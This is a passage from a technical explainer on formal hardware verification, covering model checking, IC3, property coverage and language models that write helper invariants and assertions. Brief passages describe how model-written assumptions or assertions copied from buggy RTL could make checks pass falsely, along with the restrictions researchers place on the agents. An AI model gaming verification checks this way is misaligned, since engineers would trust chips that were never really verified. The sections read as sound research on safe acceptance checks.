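The rule `one_grant` is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. If the arbiter breaks it, a finite run shows the failure. The rule `served` is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A finite run can't disprove it, because the grant might come at the next tick. But a circuit has finitely many states, so if it can ignore a request forever, it can do so by repeating a loop of states. The counterexample is a run that enters such a loop and stays in it.

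The arbiter breaks served as written. Suppose both clients ask for the bus and robin is 0, so client 0 gets it. If client 1 withdraws its request one tick later and never asks again, it never receives a grant. An engineer who considers this acceptable can add a constraint that a client keeps asking until it gets the bus:

```verilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  req1 && !ack1 |=> req1);        // |=> refers to the next tick
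```

Under this constraint, every request gets a grant within two ticks, so the engineer can replace `served` with the safety property `req1 |-> ##[0:2] ack1`. The new property is easier to check. It is also more useful, because `served` would hold even if a grant arrived after a million ticks.

### Bounded model checking and what it leaves open

Bounded model checking searches for failures in the first k ticks after reset. The checker unrolls the circuit into one formula. With I, T and P as in k-induction, the formula is:

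```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ ( ¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ) )
```

Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the checker has a bounded proof, and it can try a larger k.

A bounded proof leaves later ticks completely open. This circuit has a fault that takes a long time to appear:

```verilog
reg [15:0] n = 0;  reg bad = 0;
always @(posedge clk) begin
  n <= n + 1;
  if (n == 16'hFFFF) bad <= 1;
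end
never_bad: assert property (@(posedge clk) !bad);
```

The register `bad` becomes 1 after 65,536 clock cycles. A check with a bound of 100 cycles misses this fault because it covers only about 0.15% of the cycles needed to reach it. A chip running at 1 GHz would reach the fault in about 66 microseconds.

Engineers judge a bound by what the design can do within it. They can write a cover property, which makes the tool search for a run in which some event happens, such as a buffer filling up or a counter wrapping round. If the tool can reach every important event well within the bound, the bounded proof is much more convincing. Here, the tool would find no run for `cover property (@(posedge clk) n == 16'hFFFF)` within 100 ticks, a sign that the bound is too small. Engineers can also insert a bug on purpose and see how many ticks the tool needs to expose it. Neither method rules out a bug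 that appears only beyond the bound.

The right bound varies greatly between designs. Peled and colleagues used a bound of 30 for their small circuits. SERV, a RISC-V core that processes numbers one bit at a time, would not finish a 32-bit addition in 30 cycles. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) report in *CIll* that SERV's shortest counterexamples can be close to 100 cycles long.

If a property remains inconclusive, a team can try another engine, simplify the design or split the property into easier ones. Otherwise it can accept the risk, record the bound, explain why it considers the bound sufficient, and use simulation to test longer runs. In *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a set of talks from Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, the Google speaker warns that bounded proofs could miss corner-case bugs. An automatic acceptance check for machine-written designs also needs a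 policy for such results, because counting them as passes would favour designs that are too complicated to verify.

### Interpolation

A bounded check is a full proof if it covers enough clock cycles to reach every state the design can enter, but engineers rarely know how many cycles that takes. Other methods, including k-induction, aim to prove the property for all cycles at once.

Interpolation extracts one from a failed search for a bug. Suppose the solver has shown that no failure occurs within k ticks. The checker divides the formula into two parts:

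```
A:   I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁)
B:   T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ ( ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ) )
```

The checker calculates a formula Q from the solver's proof that A and B contradict each other. Q contains only variables from s₁, the state that A and B share. It is true in every state the circuit can reach in one tick, and false in every state from which a failure could follow within the next k − 1 ticks. Q is usually simpler than an exact description of the reachable states because it omits details the proof didn't use.

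The checker then adds the states in Q to the starting states and repeats the process. If a round adds no new states, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant and the property always holds. If a later round finds a failure, it may not be real, because Q can include states the circuit never reaches. The checker then goes back to the original starting states and increases k.

### IC3

IC3, also called property-directed reachability, avoids long formulas by considering one tick at a time. Su and colleagues say that it handles larger hardware designs than interpolation or k-induction. The arbiter can illustrate how it works, with a property that Peled and colleagues use:

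```verilog
turn: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
        req1 && ack0 |=> ack1);
```

If client 1 requests the bus while client 0 has it, client 1 must have it at the next tick. This property is true, but ordinary induction can't prove it. According to the table of grants, if both clients requested the bus while both already had it, the arbiter would withdraw both grants and the property would fail. That state is unreachable, but the checker has not yet ruled it out.

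IC3 keeps a series of sets of states called frames. As Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic-IC3*, frame F₀ contains exactly the starting states, and each later frame Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i ticks, perhaps along with some unreachable ones. For the arbiter, the proof goes like this:

1. The checker finds a state in F₁ that would break the property, with req0, req1, ack0 and ack1 all equal to 1.
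2. It asks the solver whether any state in F₀ leads there in one tick. None does, because both grants are 0 after reset, and from there the arbiter can grant the bus to only one client.
3. It could now exclude this one state, but it tries to exclude many similar states too, by dropping parts of the description. Without req0 and req1, the description is "ack0 and ack1 are both 1", and the solver confirms that the circuit still can't get there. Without ack1 as well, it would be "ack0 is 1", which the circuit can reach in one tick. So the checker keeps both grants in the description.
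4. It adds the clause "ack0 is 0 or ack1 is 0" to F₁.
5. It tests whether the clause survives another tick from any state in F₁. It does, so the checker can add it to F₂ too. The two frames are now the same, which makes them an inductive invariant.

The clause that IC3 learned is one_grant, the arbiter's other safety rule. In a harder problem, step 2 often finds an earlier state that leads to the bad one. The checker then tries to exclude that earlier state from the preceding frame. If this chain of states reaches back to a starting state, it is a real counterexample.

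IC3 struggles when the invariant it needs is hard to express as clauses about single bits. Su and colleagues give an example with three inputs, a, b and c:

```verilog
r1 <= a + b;     r2 <= c;
r3 <= a + c;     r4 <= b;
d1 <= r1 + r2;   d2 <= r3 + r4;
```

The property is that d1 always equals d2. Proving it requires the invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, which an engineer can see at once. Expressing that invariant as clauses about individual register bits takes eight clauses for the lowest bit alone, and the total grows at least in proportion to 2^W for W-bit numbers, because each higher bit depends on the carries from all the bits below it.

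### How much the checkers can handle

The Hardware Model Checking Competition offers a public measure of what these tools can do. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, describe an event in which each tool had one hour per problem on a machine with 16 processor cores. The bit-level problems describe circuits as logic gates and registers, while the word-level ones keep whole numbers and, in one track, memory arrays. The winners were:

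| Track | Winner | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | rIC3 | 274 of 330 | 99 | 175 |
| Bit-level liveness | nuXmv | 220 of 264 | 107 | 113 |
| Word-level safety | rIC3 | 267 of 330 | 97 | 170 |
| Word-level safety with arrays | Pono | 165 of 310 | 55 | 110 |

There were 86 bit-level problems (out of 594) and 171 word-level problems (out of 640) that no tool solved. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds, so the results understate how well the tools do on everyday work. They also don't measure performance on a whole commercial chip.

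In the bit-level safety track, a tool's answer counted only if a separate program could confirm it. For a failure, the tool had to supply a run that the organisers could simulate, and for a proof, a "witness circuit" that encodes the argument. The organisers rejected 18 of the 245 answers from one tool, Avy, because the evidence was invalid. Checking the evidence took 33 hours across both bit-level tracks, compared with 900 hours of solving. This fits an earlier finding by Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) that such checking accounts for only a fraction of total verification time.

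Processor cores show how soon the limits appear. Su and colleagues took 222 checks from riscv-formal for three open-source RISC-V cores, each with between about 1,300 and 3,200 lines of code. They gave three conventional engines up to five hours per property:

| Core | How it works | Checks | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | One stage | 95 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | Several cycles per instruction | 85 | 38 |
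| SERV | One bit at a time | 42 | 33 |

SERV is a tiny processor, but it was the hardest to verify because each instruction takes many cycles. The engines could prove most properties of NERV, whose instructions don't have to be followed over a long series of states.

### Ways round state explosion

Engineers usually deal with state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a design gains registers, by simplifying the problem rather than waiting for a faster engine.

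Abstraction replaces part of a design with something simpler that can do everything the original can, and possibly more. For the 16-bit counter, an engineer could let n jump to any value at each tick. A proof about the simplified circuit would also hold for the real one, but if the checker found a counterexample, the engineer would have to check whether the real circuit can reproduce it. Here the checker would find the fault in two ticks, and it is real, though the actual counter takes 65,536 ticks to reach it.

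Cutting is a form of abstraction that disconnects a signal from its logic and lets it take any value. An engineer might cut the output of a multiplier to prove that a processor handles instructions in the right order. Su and colleagues' checks use a related technique for multiplication and division, in which the riscv-formal framework replaces these operations with simpler bitwise ones. A proof then shows that the processor delivers the right operands and results to the right places, but showing that it multiplies correctly requires a separate proof of the multiplier.

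Assume-guarantee reasoning proves each part of a design on the assumption that the other parts behave correctly. Su and colleagues apply it to assertions, proving each one while assuming all the others. This is safe if the tool assumes the other assertions only for the cycles before the one it is checking, although it resembles the circular reasoning that Intel's engineers warned about in sequential equivalence checking. If any assertion could fail, there would be a first cycle in which one did. All the assertions would have held until then, so the check of the failing assertion would find the problem. But if the tool also assumed the others in the same cycle, two assertions that first fail together could each hide the other's failure.

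Symmetry lets one proof cover many similar cases. A buffer that stores 64-bit words without inspecting them should treat every bit position alike, so an engineer can prove that one bit comes out in the right order and extend the result to the other 63. The engineer must first confirm that the buffer does treat the positions alike. If one position holds an error-checking bit that the buffer calculates, the proof doesn't extend to that position.

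When these methods aren't enough, engineers can supply the missing invariant themselves, as an extra assertion called a helper. In the example with r1 to r4, `assert (r1 + r2 == r3 + r4)` makes a very hard proof easy. Writing helpers requires a detailed understanding of the design, and the Google speaker in *AI Meets Formal* says engineers often don't write them because of the manual effort.

### Use in industry

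Intel used formal proof instead of coverage-driven simulation to verify the execution units of its Core i7 processor. Arm's ISA-Formal method checks processor pipelines against a machine-readable version of the company's architecture manual. Both efforts focus on parts of a processor that have unusually exact specifications.

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports on a 2022 study with 980 respondents, in which 35% of custom-chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, where the tool generates the properties. Some designs presumably used both.

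Older figures are hard to compare with these. Siemens' *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* gives 19% for 2007, 29% for 2010 and about 32% for 2012. The 2012 figure combines property checking with automatic checks, and the two earlier ones may also include teams that only used equivalence checkers.

The Nvidia speaker in *AI Meets Formal* says formal engineers spend 8% of their time getting difficult proofs to finish, compared with 25% writing formal code and 25% debugging. But finishing these proofs is among the tasks that need the most expertise, so the speaker expects AI agents to be especially valuable for it.

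### Language models that propose helpers

Peled and colleagues tested whether language models could find the missing invariants. They gathered 94 tasks, each pairing a small design with a true property that plain induction couldn't prove, and asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, for helper invariants. A checker discarded helpers with counterexamples and searched the rest for a combination that completed the proof. Of the 94 tasks, 82 were solved by at least one setup. The best single setup, GPT-5 with up to five rounds of feedback, solved 68. Every setup found a working helper for the arbiter, and one of the suggestions was one_grant, the same rule that IC3 learns.

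The total of 82 includes 17 tasks whose solutions the researchers had put in the pool of worked examples for the prompts. Without those tasks, the success rate falls from 87% to 84%. About half of the tasks were short C loops converted to hardware, which are much simpler than typical industrial blocks.

Su and colleagues applied the idea to the RISC-V checks that the conventional engines had failed to prove. Their system, CIll, runs IC3 and k-induction first. If they fail, it gives GPT-5.2 a false counterexample from the induction step. The model reads the RTL to work out why the circuit can never reach that state, then writes helpers to exclude the state. CIll proved all 43 of the remaining checks for NERV and PicoRV32, although one took about six hours, over the five-hour limit. It proved none of the 33 checks for SERV and none of those for PicoRV32's real multiplication and division instructions.

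Once CIll had proved one instruction, the helpers from that proof made similar instructions easier to prove. Proving the immediate-add instruction took over two hours from scratch, but only 20 minutes when the researchers adapted the helpers from ordinary addition.

Peled and colleagues earlier found that showing models counterexamples made them perform worse, possibly because the messages became too long. Counterexamples were more useful in CIll, possibly because it removes irrelevant signals from each one and lets the model look up values as needed. CIll's newer models may also explain the difference.

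Fan and colleagues use a language model within IC3 to propose the more general rule when the algorithm generalises from a bad state. In one example, two copies of a controller receive the same public input but possibly different secret inputs, and the property is that both finish at the same time. Conventional IC3 learned that the lowest bit of one controller's state is 0, which is true only for the first tick. The model proposed that the two controllers are in the same state, which is true at every tick and contributes directly to the proof.

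The model can also define new quantities to observe. To compare two designs for a 16-entry buffer, it defined the number of stored items as the difference between two pointers in one design. It then related that number to the position counter in the other.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system solved 10 of 14 problems, each within an hour. The engine it was built on solved none, and two stronger engines, including rIC3, solved five each. Fan and colleagues mostly chose problems that are hard for conventional engines, so the comparison favours their system. On an easy problem, it took 21 seconds, while rIC3 took three. The system spent 87% of its total time on the solved problems waiting for the model.

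A smaller, specialised model can avoid much of this delay. In *LeGend*, Miao and Zhang (2026) train a model to analyse the whole circuit once, then use the result to predict useful clauses throughout the proof. They report that this speeds up two leading IC3 engines.

The evidence from industrial designs is thinner. The Nvidia speaker in *AI Meets Formal* presents three properties that had remained inconclusive after 10 to 12 hours. A Synopsys tool used language models to propose helpers, and about half of them were valid:

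| Property | No helpers | 4 or 5 valid helpers | 18 to 26 valid helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 cycles in 12 hours | 44 cycles in 2 hours | Proved in about 2 minutes |
| 2 | 30 cycles in 10 hours | 35 cycles in 4 hours | 40 cycles in 4 hours |
| 3 | 37 cycles in 12 hours | 38 cycles in 4 hours | 47 cycles in 4 hours |

The tool fully proved only the first property, which concerns the construction of a linked list. For the other two, the helpers added ten cycles to the bound. That may make a bug less likely, but both results are still bounded proofs. The speaker says the method has great potential but still needs to scale better.

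### Why a wrong helper can't prove a false property

Language models propose many false helpers, but a sound prover checks them, as Seufert and Scholl's equivalence checker does with the invariants suggested to it. It must prove that the helpers and the property all hold at the start, and that if they all hold in one clock cycle, they all hold in the next. If the property is false in some reachable state, no set of helpers can pass both tests.

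For the faulty counter, a model might suggest that n is always less than 200. A bounded check of 100 ticks wouldn't show that this is false. If it were true, bad would never become 1. But the suggestion fails the second test because n can go from 199 to 200 in one tick, so the property remains unproved.

This protection disappears if the helper is an assumption instead of an assertion. With `assume property (@(posedge clk) n < 200)`, the checker would check only runs where n stays below 200, and never_bad would pass. Su and colleagues therefore forbid the model to write assumptions or to change the design or the original assertions, and they count any violation as a failed run. Fan and colleagues give their agent read-only access to the RTL and no access to the prover's code. Google's workflow lets the tool assume a helper only after proving it.

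## How complete a set of properties is

A proof covers only the rules that somebody has written. Suppose a queue holds up to four words passing from one circuit to another. It should never accept a word when it is full (overflow), never deliver a word when it is empty (underflow), and always deliver words in the order they arrived. A queue that rejects every write satisfies all three rules, because it never contains anything.

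This queue works properly:

```verilog
assign wr_ok = wr_req && (count < 4);    // accept a word if there is room
assign rd_ok = rd_req && (count > 0);    // deliver a word if there is one
assign dout  = mem[rp];                  // the oldest word
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) begin count <= 0; wp <= 0; rp <= 0; end
  else begin
    if (wr_ok) begin mem[wp] <= din; wp <= wp + 1; end
    if (rd_ok) rp <= rp + 1;
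    count <= count + wr_ok - rd_ok;
  end
```

To avoid relying on the queue's own counter, the engineer adds a few lines of checking code that track the words accepted but not yet delivered. In the rules below, n is the number of those words and `oldest` is the first of them. Without the clock and reset, the rules are:

```verilog
no_overflow:    n == 4  |-> !wr_ok
no_underflow:   n == 0  |-> !rd_ok
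in_order:       rd_ok   |-> dout == oldest
```

The missing rule is that the queue must accept a word when it has room:

```verilog
accepts:        wr_req && n < 4  |-> wr_ok
```

This excludes the queue that rejects every write. Such gaps are harder to spot in larger circuits, so engineers measure how much of a design their properties check.

### Which logic the properties depend on

The cone of influence of a property is all the logic that could affect it. A tool finds it by tracing backwards from the signals in the property. For `no_overflow`, the cone contains the counter and both requests but not the stored words. For `in_order`, it contains the whole queue, so even the original three rules score 100%. This measure helps find logic that no property touches, which *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*, a paper by Jasper's engineers,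 lists as one of the aims of formal coverage. The measure can't show that the properties check the rest of the logic properly.

The proof core is usually smaller, because it contains only the logic the proof needs. The proof of `no_overflow` needs the condition `count < 4` but not `count > 0`. None of the three original proofs needs `wr_req` or `rd_req`, which suggests that no rule yet connects requests with results. But a proof can depend on a line without checking it exactly. If the queue used `count < 3` instead of `count < 4`, it would waste a quarter of its space, but `no_overflow` would still pass.

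### Mutation coverage

Mutation testing checks whether the properties detect mistakes in the design. A tool makes slightly altered versions of the design, called mutants, and reruns the proofs on each. A property that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. The table shows five mutants of the queue. The last column adds the rule `delivers`, which requires the queue to deliver a word on request whenever it has one (`rd_req && n > 0 |-> rd_ok`).

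| Change | Three original rules | With `accepts` | With `delivers` too |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count < 4` to `count < 5` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `count < 4` to `count < 3` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `count > 0` to `count > 1` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `rp + 1` to `rp + 2` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `count > 0` to `count != 0` | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Score | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

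The third mutant never delivers the last word in the queue. Because it survives, the engineer can tell that the property `delivers` is missing. The fifth behaves exactly like the original because the counter is never negative, so this mutant does not count toward the score.

A tool can't always recognise such harmless mutants. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, had GPT-5.4 write assertions for seven designs. They tested each set on 20 mutants per round and gave the model the mutants that the assertions missed, so it could strengthen them. Six designs reached scores of 90–100%. Two of these, both serial-port designs, stopped at 90% because the remaining mutants changed only simulated delays, which the formal tool ignores. The seventh design, a memory controller, reached 36.8% after four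 rounds, partly because some mutants changed its timing in ways that had no visible effect within the bounded proof.

The score also depends on which mutants the tool tries. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes AssertCoder, a system that counts the mutants each assertion detects and marks assertions that detect none for removal. With the mutants above, it would mark `no_underflow` for removal, even though that assertion would catch a queue that delivers words when empty.

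### Vacuity and constraints that exclude too much

A property of the form "if A, then B" passes whenever A never happens, which engineers call a vacuous pass. In the queue that refuses every write, `in_order` passes vacuously because `rd_ok` is never 1. Engineers usually guard against this by adding a cover property for A. Here the tool would find no run in which A happens, and the engineer would investigate.

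This check doesn't catch every empty property. For example,
`rd_ok |-> (n == 0 || n != 0)` has a reachable condition, but no circuit could violate it. Mutation testing exposes such a property because the property passes on every mutated design.

Constraints can make a whole set of properties vacuous. With `assume property (@(posedge clk) !wr_req)`, the checker considers only runs in which nothing writes to the queue. All five properties then pass on the correct queue and on every mutant in the table, so the mutation score falls from 4 of 4 to 0 of 4. If constraints contradict each other, no permitted run exists and the checker can "prove" anything. Engineers can test for such a contradiction by trying to prove a plainly false statement.

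A more plausible mistake is to assume that reads and writes never happen in the same cycle. Suppose the queue's counter wrongly goes up by one when both happen together, instead of staying the same. The counter would then be wrong from that point on, but every property passes because the constraint excludes this case. The vacuity checks pass too, because the queue can still fill, empty and deliver words. The engineer can find the problem by asking for a run in which `wr_ok` and `rd_ok` are both 1, but only if they already suspect that this case matters. Another safeguard is to turn each constraint into a property of the neighbouring circuit and prove it there.

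### Properties that fix every output

The five properties kill all the mutants that changed the queue's behaviour, and their proofs use every part of its logic. But they still allow this faulty line:

```verilog
assign wr_ok = (count < 4);    // accepts a word even if nobody is writing
```

No property requires `wr_ok` to be 0 when there is no request, so the properties allow a queue that fills with meaningless data and then delivers it in the correct order.

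A stronger check is whether the properties leave any output undecided. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) describes an analysis that finds "forgotten cases", in which the properties do not constrain an output at some point in time. The analysis examines only the properties, not the design, and the engineer can mark cases left open on purpose. In the strictest sense, a set of properties is complete if it permits exactly one output sequence for every input sequence.

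To check this, a solver can compare two imaginary circuits that both obey all the properties and receive the same inputs. If their outputs can ever differ, the set is incomplete. For the queue, the solver would find a case where both circuits are empty and nobody is writing, yet one gives `wr_ok` = 0 and the other gives 1. Two more rules close this gap and the matching one for reads:

```verilog
!wr_req |-> !wr_ok
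!rd_req |-> !rd_ok
```

Now `wr_ok` and `rd_ok` depend only on the requests and on n. Both circuits start empty, so they always accept and deliver the same words. Only `dout` can still differ, and only when the queue isn't delivering anything. Bormann (2009), in *Complete Functional Verification*, lets the engineer state that such differences don't matter:

```
determined(wr_ok);
determined(rd_ok);
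if rd_ok = 1 then determined(dout) end if;
```

The set is then complete, meaning that any two circuits that satisfy it produce the same outputs wherever those outputs matter. It therefore works much like a reference design written as rules.

Comparing two whole circuits over unlimited time would be expensive. Bormann and Busch (2012), in *Method for Determining the Quality of a Quantity of Properties*, patented a method of judging a set of properties, and Bormann's thesis explains how their checker divides the work. The engineer writes one property for each complete operation, such as a read from memory that takes nine cycles. The checker then tests three things:

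- After each operation, some property covers whatever inputs come next.
- The properties leave no doubt about whether a given operation comes next.
- Each operation fixes the outputs for its whole duration, with no gap before the next one.

With similar tests for the reset, these results extend to runs of any length by induction.

Bormann gives an example of a gap that simulation would rarely expose. A memory interface records which row is open so that it can skip reopening that row. If the property for a read doesn't require the interface to record the row correctly, a bug could corrupt the record. Usually the interface would reopen a row unnecessarily and still return the right data. It would read the wrong location only if the next address matched the corrupted value.

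The method takes engineers a lot of time. Bormann reports that experienced engineers each completely verified 2,000 to 4,000 lines of RTL per month, with a record of 8,000. At the usual rate, one engineer would have needed between about ten days and seven weeks to verify each of the three small RISC-V cores that CIll's developers tested, whereas Design Conductor built VerCore in 12 hours. The properties also depend on how the circuit works internally, so an agent that kept redesigning a circuit would have to keep rewriting them. In *Gap-free Processor Verification by S2QED and Property Generation*, Devarajegowda, Fadiheh and colleagues also call covering all of a processor's instructions laborious, and propose automating more of it.

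Bormann says that no further bugs turned up in modules that had passed the full process, although he worked for OneSpin, which sold the tool. He also says that errors can escape if the constraints exclude too much or if the properties contain the same misunderstanding as the design.

### Assertions written by language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing properties, but a passing proof is weak evidence that a machine-written assertion is useful. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a proof establishes only that the assertion is consistent with the RTL. *Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chipmaker Infineon in which several agents plan the verification, write assertions and respond to counterexamples. For a queue much like the one above, 42.85% of the assertions passed when the model wrote them in one attempt, and 100% passed when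 it received feedback. The pass rate alone does not show whether the assertions would have rejected a queue that wastes space or holds on to its last word.

The next version was tested on coverage as well. In Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Saarthi for AGI*, GPT-5 agents worked for up to five rounds without human help, adding assertions to improve coverage:

| Design | Assertions, first to last round | Passed | Coverage |
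|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correction circuit | 312 to 1,258 | 91.67% to 97.93% | 88.89% to 87.87% |
| Automotive block | 59 to 233 | 81.35% to 89.69% | 80.56% to 72.69% |
| Memory scheduler | 35 to 37 | 40.00% to 43.80% | 55.64% to 55.20% |
| Bus interface | 104 to 232 | 62.50% to 59.99% | 45.36% to 48.93% |
| Signal filter | 53 to 203 | 81.13% to 80.30% | 73.14% to 64.37% |
| Floating-point multiplier | 126 to 264 | 61.91% to 58.71% | 64.72% to 82.45% |

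Coverage fell on four of the six designs, even though each ended with more assertions. Adding a property can't make a set check less, so the agents may have weakened or replaced earlier properties. An engineer's guidance helped much more. On the signal filter, coverage rose from 73% to 92% with the same number of assertions, all of which then passed.

In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models*, Müller, Jha and colleagues also found that assertions can pass without covering most of the design. They used GPT-5 mini to write 230 assertions for a pattern generator from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Only 23.9% had valid syntax. Of those, 94.7% passed, but they covered just 38.4% of the design.

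### Comparing an assertion with a trusted one

If an expert has already written the right assertion, a tool can compare a model's version with it directly. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, test whether each version implies the other. If both implications hold, the two are equivalent. Otherwise the new one is weaker, stronger or unrelated, as in these versions of `accepts`:

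```verilog
reference:   wr_req && n < 4   |-> wr_ok
weaker:      wr_req && n < 3   |-> wr_ok
stronger:    wr_req && n <= 4  |-> wr_ok
unrelated:   rd_req && n < 4   |-> rd_ok
```

The stronger version fails on a correct queue, so an engineer will notice it. The weaker version is more dangerous because it passes on both the correct queue and the mutant that holds only three words.

Fu and colleagues trained SVA Generator, a model with 8 billion parameters, to translate precise English descriptions into assertions. Of its answers with valid syntax, 96.9% of the simplest and 62.1% of the most deeply nested were equivalent to the reference. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 17.5 percentage points lower on the most deeply nested ones. But only 74.2% of SVA Generator's answers at that level had valid syntax, so a single attempt succeeded about 46% of the time. The test assertions came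 from the same company's collection as the training data, which may have raised the model's scores. Each description already stated a property, so the test did not measure whether the model could identify the properties a design needs.

### Verify the Verifier

The most informative test of machine-written assertions started from bugs that existing tests had missed. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 564 bugs into four OpenTitan blocks. Of these, 241 passed every test in the blocks' own testbenches. One testbench, for example, skips any pulse whose length differs from the expected one, so it can't detect a bug that changes the length. The team then removed duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and some that the tools couldn't handle, which left 68.

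Claude Opus 5.5 read the documentation and a record of every signal in the passing simulations, and reported behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation. It then wrote assertions to capture each contradiction. An assertion qualified if it failed on the faulty design, held on the original, and had a reachable condition. An assertion that failed on the original was a false positive.

| Block | Bugs confirmed | Assertions qualified | False positives | Other |
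|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | 15 of 24 | 28 | 27 | 6 |
| Pattern generator | 8 of 16 | 11 | 31 | 0 |
| Serial interface | 14 of 16 | 25 | 19 | 3 |
| Random number generator | 4 of 12 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 41 of 68 | 71 | 86 | 10 |

The system confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs, compared with 11 when the model wrote assertions without the simulation records or the related RTL excerpts. For another 14, it described the bug correctly but failed to write a qualifying assertion. Some of the remaining bugs may not have violated any documented requirement.

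Most of the 86 false positives came from three blocks, where they correctly expressed a documented requirement that the original RTL doesn't meet. According to the documentation, disabling a channel of the pattern generator is equivalent to resetting it, but in the RTL, a channel disabled partway through a pattern stays active. This contradiction caused all 31 of the pattern generator's false positives. When the team ran the system on the four unmodified blocks, it reported nine anomalies, all real contradictions between the documents and the RTL.

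"False positive" here means only that the assertion disagrees with the original RTL, and somebody still has to decide whether the RTL or the document is wrong. The specification that Müller, Jha and colleagues gave their models contains the same sentence about disabling a channel. If their RTL behaved the same way, an assertion that followed the sentence faithfully would have lowered the pass rate.

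A real project has no bug-free original, so an engineer would have to examine every failing assertion. If the proportions were the same, about 55% of the failures would not point to the bug the engineer was looking for.

### Assertions copied from the design

A model can raise its pass rate by reading the RTL and describing what it does. Suppose a designer has mistakenly written `count < 3` in the queue. A model that treats the code as correct might write:

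```verilog
wr_req && n < 3  |-> wr_ok
n == 3           |-> !wr_ok
```

Both assertions pass, and a set built this way could be complete and kill every mutant. Coverage, mutation, vacuity and completeness checks would miss the error because they compare the properties only with the design or with each other. Comparing the first assertion with an expert's version would show that it is too weak, but only if an expert has written one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model saw the RTL when it wrote its first assertions, so its high mutation scores show that the assertions detect changes to the design, but not that the design is correct.

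Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues therefore take every required behaviour from the documentation. They give the model the relevant RTL only for finding signal names and the conditions under which a requirement applies. Müller, Jha and colleagues are stricter and extract only a list of signal names from the RTL.

Copying the design can also be deliberate. *LLM-Assisted Assertion Generation for Formal Property Verification* (Homs Gisbert, 2025) proposes recording a design's current behaviour as a "snapshot" of assertions, then checking later changes by people or AI systems against it. This can catch an agent that breaks a working feature. But if the snapshot includes the three-word limit, a change that fixes the limit will fail the check.

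A model that writes properties from RTL doesn't always repeat the RTL's bugs. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes AutoSVA2, a system in which GPT-4 wrote correct assertions from faulty RTL and exposed previously unknown bugs. A model may infer the designer's intention from names, comments or familiar patterns, so it could notice that a four-word queue stops at three. It has fewer of these clues when the design is unusual.

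## Timing, power and layout checks before manufacture

Property and equivalence proofs treat each clock tick as a single step and assume that every signal settles before the next one. On a real chip, signals take time to pass through gates and wires, so a chip can fail because one signal arrives late, even if its netlist passed an equivalence check. It can also fail because two wires touch, the supply voltage sags or a wire wears out. Engineers check the finished layout for these risks during signoff.

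### Shapes and connections

Design-rule checking (DRC) compares the shapes in a layout with the factory's rules on widths, spacings and overlaps. In ASAP7, the academic process that VerCore uses, the corners of two shapes on the lowest metal layer must be at least 20 nanometres apart (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*). The checker reports the coordinates of every violation. Layout programs try to repair violations automatically but often leave some behind. On one RISC-V processor, Cadence's program reduced the number of violations from 9,395 to 2,750.

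Design rule checking (DRC) assumes that the factory's rule file is correct, and sometimes that the designer's labels are too. In high-voltage processes, a wire's required spacing can depend on its voltage, which the checker reads from text in the layout file. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) describes an oscillator with 33 violations of a voltage rule. An agent cleared them all by adding voltage labels, without changing the circuit, but wrong labels might have cleared them too.

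A layout with a missing wire can satisfy every design rule. Layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) catches this by working out which circuit the shapes form and comparing it with the netlist. The checker finds a transistor wherever a gate electrode crosses a strip of active silicon, then follows the metal from layer to layer to find which terminals connect. If two wires touch by mistake, two signals in the netlist become one in the layout, and the checker reports a short.

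LVS checks that the layout matches the netlist, but not that the netlist is correct. Layout software adds gates to the netlist, such as buffers that strengthen weak signals and the tree of buffers that carries the clock. The layout should match this final netlist, so engineers need to prove the final netlist equivalent to the RTL, not just the one from synthesis.

Liu and colleagues at first judged agents' layout repairs by DRC alone, because the certified LVS rules for ASAP7 need a 2018 version of a commercial tool that few academic groups can obtain. They later wrote their own checker and found that none of 648 successful repairs by three models had changed a connection or a device. The strictest version of the check flagged 116 circuit-breaking edits in other runs, all of which DRC had already rejected. These results are reassuring about these models, but deleting a wire may not create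 an illegal shape for DRC to catch, so an acceptance check still needs LVS.

### Static timing analysis

Static timing analysis calculates the earliest and latest times each signal could arrive, without simulating any inputs. To find the latest time, the program works forwards from the registers and adds each gate's delay to the latest arrival time among its inputs. One pass through the circuit bounds the delay of every path, even though the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit.

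A register needs its input to stay steady for a short time before the clock edge, the setup time, and for a short time after it, the hold time. For a path from one register to another, this gives two conditions:

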